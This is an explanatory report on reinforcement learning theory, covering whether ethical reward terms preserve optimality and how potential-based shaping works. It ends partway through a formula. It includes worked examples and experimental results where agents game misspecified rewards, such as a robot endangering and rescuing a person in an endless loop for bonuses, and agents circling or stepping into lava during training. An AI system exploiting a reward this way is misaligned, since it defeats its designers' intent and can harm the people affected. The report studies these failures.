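# Whether adding ethical terms to the reward preserves optimality guarantees in reinforcement learning

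## What reinforcement learning guarantees and what an ethical term could change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The designer sets a numerical reward for each step, and the agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. For a large class of problems, mathematicians have proved that a best policy exists and that some simple algorithms find it.

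Machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, has adopted reinforcement learning. If an agent learns whatever the reward favours, an obvious way to get ethical behaviour is to change the reward by adding a bonus for helping, subtracting a penalty for harm, or imposing a constraint. This report calls any such addition an "ethical term", and calls the reward for the agent's own task, before the addition, the "individual reward". The theorems mostly still hold after the addition, but they then describe the best policy for the changed reward.

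### How designers put ethics into the reward

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work that combines the two fields. They narrowed 605 results to a few dozen papers (the review gives the number as 62 in one place and 48 in another). Twenty-two of these change the reward function, and eight change the policy directly. Many papers give the agent two objectives by placing an ethical reward alongside one for profit or efficiency. Others treat ethics as a constraint, sometimes penalising bad behaviour but not rewarding good behaviour. Others study several agents and equate ethical behaviour with what benefits the group, typically in games where agents can share or steal scarce resources. The review lists only six papers with mathematical proofs, so for most of this literature any guarantee has to come from the general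 theory.

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) criticise both constraints and single combined rewards, the two main approaches. They argue that constraints are brittle when a rule is ambiguous or circumstances change. They also argue that a combined reward hides the trade-offs inside it, and that because moral objectives rarely share a common scale, the behaviour depends on how the designer happened to scale each one. They leave open whether any ethical guidance for a reinforcement learner can avoid ending up as one number. That worry is partly philosophical, but much of it can be stated precisely in mathematical terms.

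### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. A policy is deterministic if it never randomises and stationary if it does not change over time. The return is the sum of all rewards, with each later reward counting for less:

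r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 at every step therefore gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, contains a two-state example. Suppose the agent is a delivery robot that starts on a busy pavement. At each step it can stay on the pavement, for a reward of 1, or turn into a quiet back lane, for a reward of ½. Once in the lane, it can't return and earns ½ per step. With γ = 0.9, staying on the pavement forever is worth 10 and turning into the lane immediately is worth 5.

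The value function of a policy gives its expected return from each state. The optimal value V(s) is the highest that any policy can reach from s, and it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

In words, the best achievable return from a state is the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For the lane, this gives V = ½ + 0.9V, so V = 5. For the pavement, staying gives 1 + 0.9V and turning off gives ½ + 0.9 × 5 = 5. The equation holds at V = 10, where staying is the better action.

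### The three guarantees

In any finite discounted MDP (finitely many states and actions, γ below 1), some policy is stationary, deterministic and uniformly optimal, meaning that it needs no memory or randomness and is best from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the stronger result that the uniformly optimal policies are exactly those that choose, in every state, only actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman equation. In constrained MDPs, where some expected returns have to reach set thresholds, the best policy can depend on the starting state or require memory or randomness.

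The second guarantee concerns value iteration, an algorithm that starts from any guess at V and repeatedly replaces it with the result of putting it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the standard proof that this converges. The proof applies one round to each of two different guesses. For any given action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves γ times an average of the differences between the guesses. Taking the best action in each calculation cannot widen the gap, so each round shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size. A map with this property is called a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads to a single fixed point, which here is V.

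Because the rewards cancel, the rate of convergence depends only on γ, and changing the reward does not affect it. A bigger reward only puts the first guess further from the answer. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, RL Theory's formula gives 44 rounds to reduce the error to 0.1 from a first guess of zero. If an ethical bonus raised the maximum reward to 1,000, the formula would give 110.

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually lacks. Q-learning does without them. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves the relevant entry a fraction α of the way towards what the agent has just observed:

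Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The table converges to the true optimal values with probability one if the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever, and the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the step-size condition already implies that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, because finitely many steps of size at most 1 cannot sum to infinity.

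The condition on visits is awkward for ethics because it requires the agent to keep trying the actions that the ethical term penalises. In this example, the robot has to keep returning to the pavement, which takes a reset because the lane has no exit. Some papers in the 2024 review also require behaviour to stay ethical during training, which the convergence theorem does not guarantee. The theorem also does not cover large problems where a neural network replaces the table, and Vishwanath and colleagues note that such networks often fail to converge to an optimum.

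### Adding a term gives another MDP

Suppose an ethical term F(s, a, s′), like the reward R, is bounded, does not change over time, and depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Then R + F has the same three properties, and replacing R with R + F while keeping the states, actions, transitions and discount factor gives an ordinary MDP. The optimality proofs do not depend on what the reward represents, so a stationary, deterministic, uniformly optimal policy exists for R + F, value iteration converges to the optimal value function, and Q-learning finds an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

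The dependence on the next state causes no trouble. As He and Cevher (2023), in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, note, one can replace a reward on (s, a, s′) by its average over the possible next states. If staying on the pavement carried a one in ten chance of bumping into somebody, and a bump cost 5, the designer could just as well charge 0.5 for staying. (Whether a certain small charge and a rare large one are morally equivalent is another matter. For expected return they are.)

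The conditions on F exclude some natural ethical terms. A fine that rises with each past offence depends on history, so it fits the model only if the designer adds the number of past offences to the state. A penalty of minus infinity is not bounded. A term that depends on what other agents do changes over time while those agents are still learning.

Affinity-based reinforcement learning, which Ghasemi and Crowley discuss with some approval, is a less obvious exception. It subtracts a penalty λL from the expected reward, where L is the mean squared distance between the agent's action probabilities and those of a "virtuous" template policy. The penalty depends on these probabilities, not on the action the agent takes. Consider a single decision between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, with a template that picks each half the time and λ = 1. If the agent picks the first action with probability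 p, the objective is p + (1 − p)/2 − (p − ½)². Its maximum is 0.8125, at p = ¾. Always choosing the first action gives only 0.75, and always choosing the second gives 0.25. The only optimal policy randomises, so a deterministic optimum is no longer guaranteed and the combined problem is not an ordinary MDP.

### How much individual return the term can cost

When F does meet the conditions, the designer may lose optimality for the individual reward, but that loss has a simple limit. Suppose F never exceeds e in size. Let A be a policy that is optimal for the individual reward and B a policy that is optimal for the sum. Let J be the individual return of a policy and C its combined return, both from the same starting state.

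For any fixed policy, J and C differ by at most e at the first step, γe at the next, γ²e after that, and so on, which adds up to e/(1 − γ). This is the reward half of a result known as the simulation lemma, which compares one policy in two slightly different MDPs; *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has a recent statement of it. The step from one policy to two follows Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Add and subtract the combined returns:

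J(A) − J(B) = ( J(A) − C(A) ) + ( C(A) − C(B) ) + ( C(B) − J(B) )

The middle bracket is zero or negative because B is optimal for the sum. Each of the other two is at most e/(1 − γ), so B loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) of individual return. With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.2/0.1 = 2. If individual rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10, so the loss is at most a fifth of the maximum possible return.

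The robot example shows that no tighter bound holds in general. Suppose the ethical term is −e for each step the robot stays on the pavement and +e for every other step.

| Size e of the term | Combined return, staying | Combined return, turning off | Optimal for the sum | Individual return lost | Bound 2e/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | staying | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 | both | 0 or 5 | 5 |
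| 0.3 | 7 | 8 | turning off | 5 | 6 |

At e = 0.25 the two policies tie, and a robot that chooses the lane loses exactly what the bound allows. The same happens at e = 0.1 if the lane's reward is 0.8 instead of ½. Both options then have a combined return of 9, and choosing the lane loses the full 2 the bound allows.

The bound is often pessimistic, though. In a problem that never ends, adding the same constant to every step raises all returns equally and changes no choice, so what counts is the spread between the highest and lowest value of F. A pure penalty between −e and 0 has half the spread of a term between −e and +e, and it can cost at most e/(1 − γ). (In tasks that the agent can end early this argument fails, because a constant then rewards or punishes staying in the game.)

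A very small ethical term may not change the optimal policy. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the suboptimal ones have a smallest shortfall from the individual optimum. If 2e/(1 − γ) is below that shortfall, every deterministic policy that is optimal for the sum is also optimal for the individual reward. The term can then only break ties between policies that were already optimal. For the robot, the smallest shortfall is 5, and the optimal policy does not change until e reaches 0.25.

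### Three questions to keep apart

The word "optimal" has now appeared in two senses, and the ethical requirement is a third thing again. For any proposed ethical term there are three separate things to ask:

1. Is the combined problem still an ordinary MDP?
2. Do the policies that are optimal for the individual reward stay optimal?
3. Do the policies that are optimal for the combined reward meet the ethical requirement?

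Suppose the requirement is that the robot leave the pavement. The theory applies at both e = 0.1 and e = 0.3. At e = 0.1, the individual optimum is preserved and the robot stays among the pedestrians. At e = 0.3, the robot leaves the pavement, but the individual optimum is not preserved. A proof that Q-learning converges on the combined reward is therefore not evidence of ethical behaviour, because it doesn't show whether the robot meets the requirement or whether the individual optimum is preserved.

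Read strictly, the second question is about policy invariance, which requires the whole set of optimal policies to stay the same. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one, has this property. An ethical term of this form preserves the policies that are optimal for the individual reward, so if all of them are unethical, it cannot make an ethical policy optimal.

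### Vector rewards and occupancy measures

Adding R and F fixes an exchange rate between the task and the ethics before learning starts. A multi-objective MDP postpones the choice of rate by making the reward a vector, here with an individual and an ethical component. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) formally defines these models and notes that machine ethics researchers use them to attach an ethical value to states of the world. Each policy then has two expected returns. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one, but often neither dominates. For example, if the ethical reward is −1 for each step on which the robot stays on the pavement and +1 for every other step, staying forever has the returns (10, −10) and turning off at once has (5, 10).

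To choose between such pairs, most methods apply a scalarisation function, which turns the vector into one number. The simplest kind is linear scalarisation, a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 on the individual reward, it gives R + wF, where w is the ethical weight. This is the earlier sum with F multiplied by w, and the three guarantees hold for any finite w.

Occupancy measures make it easier to see what an ethical term can and cannot change. The occupancy of a state-action pair under a policy is the expected number of times the agent visits it, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot tosses a coin once, at the start, to decide whether to stay on the pavement forever or turn off into a lane at once. Its occupancies are 5 for staying, 0.5 for turning off and 4.5 for carrying on in the lane, which add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*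 (Szepesvári, 2020) multiplies occupancies by 1 − γ, so that they add up to one and give the share of discounted time spent on each state-action pair.

The expected return is the sum over all pairs of each pair's occupancy times its reward. For the coin-tossing robot, the individual return is 5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ + 4.5 × ½ = 7.5, and the ethical return is −5 + 0.5 + 4.5 = 0. The formula is linear because a pair's reward is the same on every visit, so only the discounted count of visits matters. The combined return of any policy is therefore its individual return plus w times its ethical return. Linearity also means that mixing two policies mixes their returns in proportion. For example, the coin-tossing robot's returns, (7.5, 0), are halfway between (10, −10) and (5, 10).

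Every policy for this robot has a pair of returns somewhere on the line between those two points. A weighted sum is highest at one end of the line, and the best end switches from the pavement to the lane as w passes ¼. When w is exactly ¼, every point on the line is equally good.

Occupancies also explain why memory doesn't help in an MDP. RL Theory shows that for any policy and any starting distribution, some memoryless policy has the same occupancies. In each state, it chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's occupancy there. A memoryless robot therefore matches the coin-tosser by staying on the pavement with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, at every step. It then has the same expected return as the coin-tosser for every reward on states and actions, individual or ethical.

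Yet the memoryless robot eventually leaves the pavement with probability one, while the coin-tossing robot has a one-half chance of staying among the pedestrians forever. The expected discounted return cannot capture that difference for any reward on these states and actions, whatever the ethical weight.

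## A bonus for rescues and the theorem on potential-based shaping

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none on the way back.

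Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent during training. The idea comes from animal training, where a dog might first get a treat for going near the slippers and later only for bringing them. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a robot footballer that gets a bonus for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and there is no discounting. A bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal raises that move's reward to 2, while a move back still has a reward of −1. Moving forward and back therefore adds 1 to the total, so the agent can always increase its total reward by repeating the two moves once more before reaching the goal.

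In this literature the extra reward is only a training aid. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent trains on R + F while researchers still judge it on R alone, so a bonus that changes the optimal policy is a bug. But an ethical term is often meant to change the optimal policy, and by the theorem, the potential-based shaping that stops the bicycle from circling cannot do that.

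### A bonus for each rescue

Suppose a robot with a job to do comes across a person at risk. In the state Danger, it can either leave, which earns 4.2 and ends the episode, or rescue the person, which earns nothing and leads to the state Safe. In Safe, it can either finish its job, which earns 4 and ends the episode, or endanger the person again, which earns nothing and leads back to Danger. The discount factor is 0.9.

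Without an ethical term, the robot leaves, because leaving is worth 4.2 and rescuing and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. After a rescue, the reward for the job is slightly smaller and arrives one step later.

The designer now adds a bonus of 1 for each rescue. Rescuing and finishing rises to 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which beats leaving, but there is something better still. The robot can rescue the person, endanger them, rescue them again, and carry on forever. That earns 1 on every second step:

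1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

This endless loop is the optimal policy for the combined reward, but it is the robot's worst option for the job because the robot never earns any individual reward.

The table gives the return from Danger for each of the robot's three courses of action, under five versions of the reward.

| Ethical term | Leave | Rescue, then finish | Rescue and endanger forever | Optimal from Danger |
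|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0 | leave |
| Bonus of 1 per rescue | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.26 | the loop |
| Bonus of 0.7 per rescue | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.68 | rescue, then finish |
| Potential of 1 in Safe | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0 | leave |
| Penalty of 0.7 for leaving | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0 | rescue, then finish |

Every row is an ordinary MDP, and under the usual conditions Q-learning would find the policy in the last column, which in the second row is the loop.

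A smaller bonus works in this example. Any bonus above 0.6 makes rescuing better than leaving, and the loop becomes better than finishing only when the bonus passes about 0.84. But this range depends on the numbers. If the reward for leaving were 4.5, the bonus would have to exceed 0.9 to make rescuing better, and the loop would already be the best option at that point, so no bonus per rescue would produce the behaviour the designer wants.

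A one-off penalty for leaving is safer here. Anything above 0.6 makes rescuing and finishing optimal, and a larger penalty does no further damage, because the robot can't earn anything by going round in circles to avoid it. (How large a penalty must be in general depends on the rest of the MDP.)

### The same wish as a potential

The trouble with the bonus is that it pays for arriving in Safe and charges nothing for going back. A potential repairs this. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, and the robot receives the discounted change in that number as an extra reward:

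F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 1 in Safe and 0 everywhere else, including the end of the episode. Rescuing the person then adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward, and endangering them adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Over one round of the loop, the robot gains 0.9 and then loses 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, so the total is zero.

Finishing the job also reduces the reward by 1, for the same reason, so rescuing and finishing is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 3.6. Leaving is still worth 4.2, so the potential has removed the incentive to rescue anybody as well as the loop.

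### The theorem and its proof

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this always happens. Suppose Φ is a bounded function of the state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Then a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R.

The shortest proof follows a single path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards along it, with their discounts, add up to

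(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so do γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode has ended, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γᵀ approaches zero and Φ(s_T) is bounded, so the first term also approaches zero. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

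In the example, Φ is zero in Danger, so all three returns from Danger are unchanged. The returns from Safe all drop by 1. Finishing falls from 4 to 3, and endangering the person and then leaving falls from 3.78 to 2.78.

Klassen presents a different proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation to get the Bellman equation of the shaped problem. The telescoping argument has the advantage of covering all policies at once, including those that randomise or use memory. It also covers policies that are only nearly optimal, because shaping does not change how far any policy falls short of the optimum. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, points this out and traces a similar result to a 1975 paper by Porteus.

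A potential is always bounded when there are finitely many states. Boundedness matters when the state includes something that can grow without limit, such as a count of past rescues. A potential that grew as fast as γᵀ shrinks would leave a remainder that never shrinks to zero, and an agent could increase its return by raising the count. Without discounting, γᵀ does not shrink, so Klassen also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state where no more reward is available.

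### Why the converse is weaker than it sounds

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any extra reward F that does not have the potential form, there is some environment, meaning some choice of transition probabilities and individual reward R, in which optimising R + F produces a policy that is suboptimal for R. This does not necessarily happen in every environment. The abstract of the 1999 paper includes the qualification "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

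A bonus of 0.5 per rescue does not have the potential form, because a trip from Danger to Safe and back earns a positive total bonus. In the example, the optimal policy is still to leave. With the bonus, leaving is worth 4.2, rescuing and finishing is worth 4.1, and repeating the trip forever is worth 2.63. If leaving were worth 4 instead, the same bonus would make rescuing optimal.

So the converse limits what a designer can promise without knowing the environment. *Inverse RL*, another set of lecture notes, states its assumption that the transition probabilities may be anything at all. *Reward Shaping* calls it a partial converse for this reason and mentions later work by Jenner and colleagues that needs only weaker assumptions. A designer who knows the MDP can compute whether a given bonus changes the optimum.

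### Where the episode ends

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, because a nonzero potential there can reverse the agent's choice. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should prefer the second. However, the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second has a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the first state for any γ above 10/99.

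This happens because the telescoping sum leaves a remainder, γᵀΦ(s_T), when the final state has a non-zero potential, and that remainder depends on where the agent chose to finish. Withholding the shaping reward on the last move does not help, as Grześ points out, because the remainder then depends on the potential of the state just before the end. The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where a particular episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

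An ethical designer could break this condition on purpose. Suppose the episode ends in one state if the robot has left the person in danger and in another if it has finished the job, and the first state has a potential of −1. Leaving then earns 4.2 − 0.9 = 3.3, less than the 3.6 for rescuing and finishing, so the robot rescues the person. The added term still has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but it acts as a penalty of 0.9 for leaving, and the guarantee does not cover it.

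Adding a constant reward to every step can violate the same condition. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), but the potential at the end of an episode must be zero. If the designer adds 0.5 to every step in the rescue example, leaving is worth 4.7, rescuing and finishing 4.55, and the loop 5. The robot again endangers and rescues the same person forever, even without a bonus for rescues, because only the loop keeps the episode going.

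The problem also arises in practice when episodes have time limits. Researchers usually stop training episodes after a fixed number of steps, and the potential of the agent's final state is rarely zero. Suppose the potential of Safe is 10 and the episode stops after three steps. A robot that rescues, endangers and rescues again finishes in Safe with a shaped return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, against 4.2 for leaving. With a limit of eleven steps, repeating the same cycle returns only 0.9¹¹ × 10 ≈ 3.14, and leaving is optimal again.

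Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, work out how long is long enough. For rewards between 0 and R_max and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, a limit of H steps preserves the optimal policy if

γᴴ < (best return − second-best return) / (Φ_max + R_max/(1 − γ))

For a robot that starts in Danger, with a potential of 10 in Safe, the right-hand side is 0.6/52 and the condition requires a limit of 43 steps. This is stricter than necessary, since the longest limit that misleads the robot is seven steps. Canonaco and colleagues also show that in tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach it within the limit.

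The obvious alternative is to treat the cut-off as the end of the episode and set the potential to zero there. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that in goal-reaching tasks, every episode that misses the goal then has the same return, however close the agent came. The paper therefore does not set the final potentials to zero, and accepts a weaker guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

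### An ethical term that changes the optimum cannot have the guarantee

No choice of potential would solve the designer's problem. Whatever numbers the designer assigns to Danger and Safe, all three returns from Danger shift by the same amount, the potential of Danger, and leaving stays 0.6 ahead. A potential can't break a tie either. If leaving yielded 3.6, the same two options would be tied for best before and after shaping.

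Stopping training a little early does not help much either. If a policy's shaped return from Danger is within 0.1 of the best, its return under the individual reward is also within 0.1 of the best. Each rescue lowers that return by 0.6, so such a policy rescues the person at most one time in six.

The penalty for leaving works because it does not have the potential form. If it did, finishing would have to change Safe's potential into zero at no charge, so the potential of Safe would be 0. Leaving carries a charge of 0.7, so the potential of Danger would be 0.7. Rescuing would then also have to cost 0.7, and it costs nothing. (Potentials that depend on the action as well as the state offer no way round this, since a designer who wants to keep the guarantee must remove them from the final Q-values, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025).)

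An ethical term can therefore either be guaranteed to preserve the individual optimum or change an unethical optimum into an ethical one, but not both.

Potentials still have two uses in ethical design. When the individual optimum is already ethical, they can help an agent that is slow to find it. They can also be added to a reward in which another term, such as a penalty, already makes ethical behavior optimal, because the theorem preserves the optimum of whatever reward the potential joins. For example, once the penalty of 0.7 for leaving is in the reward, the designer can add a potential for Safe to encourage early rescues, and rescuing and finishing stays optimal.

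### A potential is a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011, first released in 2003) explains how a potential affects a learner by comparing two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards and starts with an ordinary table of Q-values. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that if the two agents go through the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

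In the rescue example, suppose the potential is 1 in Safe, the step size is ½, and the shaped agent's table starts at zero. On the first rescue, the shaped agent receives a reward of 0.9 and values the next state at 0, so it raises its entry for rescuing by 0.45. The other agent receives a reward of 0 and values the next state at 1, which is discounted to 0.9, so it also raises its entry by 0.45. If both then endanger the person, the shaped agent receives a reward of −1, and the next state is worth 0.9 × 0.45 after discounting. The other agent receives a reward of 0, gives the next state the same value, and subtracts its starting entry of 1, so the error is −0.595 for both.

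The two tables always differ by Φ(s) in every entry for state s. Most ways of choosing actions, including always taking the best-looking action and the usual schemes for mixing in random ones, depend only on the differences between the entries for one state. Two agents that choose in such a way therefore have the same probabilities for every next action.

This is another way to understand the theorem, because Q-learning converges to the optimal values from any starting table, and the potential's influence therefore fades with experience. An ethical potential is a first guess about how valuable the safe states are, and the agent unlearns the guess if it is wrong under the individual reward.

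Learning speed can depend heavily on the initial Q-values. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a distant goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem if these values are too low. In deterministic environments, learning time stays polynomial if they are too high.

Even with a perfect potential, learning can be slow if the Q-values start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal, so every optimal move had a shaped reward of zero and every other move a negative one. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0.01, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the values start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise the good one, while if they start too low, a poor action it tries early can look better than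 a good one it has not tried.

One proposed fix adds a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This shifts the reward for every ordinary move by the same amount, which can make up for a badly chosen starting table. The optimal policy does not change, because the return of every finished episode shifts by the same constant. But the reward for the last move changes by the whole constant, because final states keep a potential of zero. The agent may then head for any ending, or avoid all of them, including the goal.

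### A navigation experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how far training can depart from the theorem's guarantee. Their agent had to cross a 9 by 9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The way was blocked by a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other, and both had a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with a reward of zero. The agent had no memory and saw only an area of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares around itself. It received a reward only for reaching the goal, and the reward was larger if it got there sooner. Episodes lasted at most 324 steps, and the discount factor was 0.99.

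The agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural-network policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar changed only the reward and preregistered their main comparisons. They tested two potentials, both rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored obstacles, and the other used the length of the shortest open path. As a control, they gave a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away, similar to the bicycle reward. The study has 160 runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward.

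The theorem applies almost exactly to the two potentials, because the remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) at the time limit is at most about 0.04 times the largest potential. The agent's limited view does not change this, because the sum telescopes along every path.

The table shows the results for the lava task. The success score is the success rate averaged over training, from 0 to 1, and the death rate is the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps.

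| Lava task | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success score, 7 × 7 view | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Success score, 5 × 5 view | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Early death rate, 7 × 7 view | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Early death rate, 5 × 5 view | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% | not tested |

None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned either task. The trained agents went round in loops in almost every episode. By the calculation in the study, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares can be worth about 2 in discounted bonuses, while the reward for reaching the goal never exceeds 1. This is the bicycle's failure again, 28 years later and with a neural network. (The low death rate in the last column is no credit to the bonus. An agent that circles on the spot seldom walks into lava.)

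Both potentials leave the optimal policy essentially unchanged, but only the shortest-path potential helped a great deal. It leads the agent through the gap, which an unshaped agent struggles to find. Its advantage over no shaping is only just statistically significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007).

More important for ethics, the agent died more than twice as often early in training with the straight-line potential as it did with no shaping. This happens because, to protect the optimum, the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava. In this study it is negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward is about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards come to the same discounted total whether the agent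 dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate 0.5.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also lowered the potential of squares next to lava, as a designer might do to discourage an agent from coming close to harm. The early death rate was 56.3%, slightly above the 53.3% without this change, and the success score hardly changed. A potential can penalise the agent for approaching the lava, but it must offset that penalty with a bonus when the agent steps in. The lowered potential also penalises the agent for approaching the gap, which lies in the same row as the lava.

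The comparison of death rates was exploratory and used one algorithm on one small task. But the analysis of single steps predicted the direction of the difference, and with the smaller view, the gap between the straight-line potential and no shaping was large (39 percentage points, interval 30 to 48). If the lava stood for injuries to other people, the theorem would still hold for this agent, but it would not protect the people the agent hurt during training.

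In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, whereas all ten unshaped runs did. The failed agents looped until time ran out, and nobody has explained why. One possible cause was a side effect of negative potentials. When the agent stands still, the shaping reward is (γ − 1)Φ(s), so a negative potential gives it a small positive reward for every wasted step. Discounting offsets this reward over a whole episode, but PPO learns from the rewards of individual steps and short stretches. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than episodes that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

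To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every state except terminal states, the kind of offset Müller and Kudenko had proposed. Standing still now brought a small penalty instead of a small reward, and the ranking of policies could change by no more than 0.04. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the agents looped about as often as before. The offset also weakened the signal for reaching the goal, because the shaping term subtracted almost the whole constant on the last step. They suggest two explanations but tested neither. An agent with a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole grid, or the automatic rescaling of rewards in their software may have distorted the shaping.

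## Ethics shaping from human behaviour and bonuses attached to actions

A potential cannot turn an unethical optimum into an ethical one, so a designer who wants that change needs another kind of term. Wu and Lin (2018) first shaped rewards for ethical reasons in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wanted to spare designers from listing every ethical situation an agent might meet. For example, a shopping robot may come across a lost child or a wet floor, and a reward for shopping gives it no incentive to deal with either.

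Wu and Lin take the missing rewards from records of human behaviour. The people recorded can be jogging or wandering about instead of doing the robot's job, because Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to achieve. Such records are easier to collect than demonstrations of the job.

### How human records become a reward

Let h(a) be the estimated probability that a person in a given state takes action a. To estimate it, the method counts how often people took each action in that state and subtracts the average count. If Δ(a) is the result for action a, and C is the designer's confidence in the human data, then h(a) is proportional to

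(C / (1 − C))^Δ(a)

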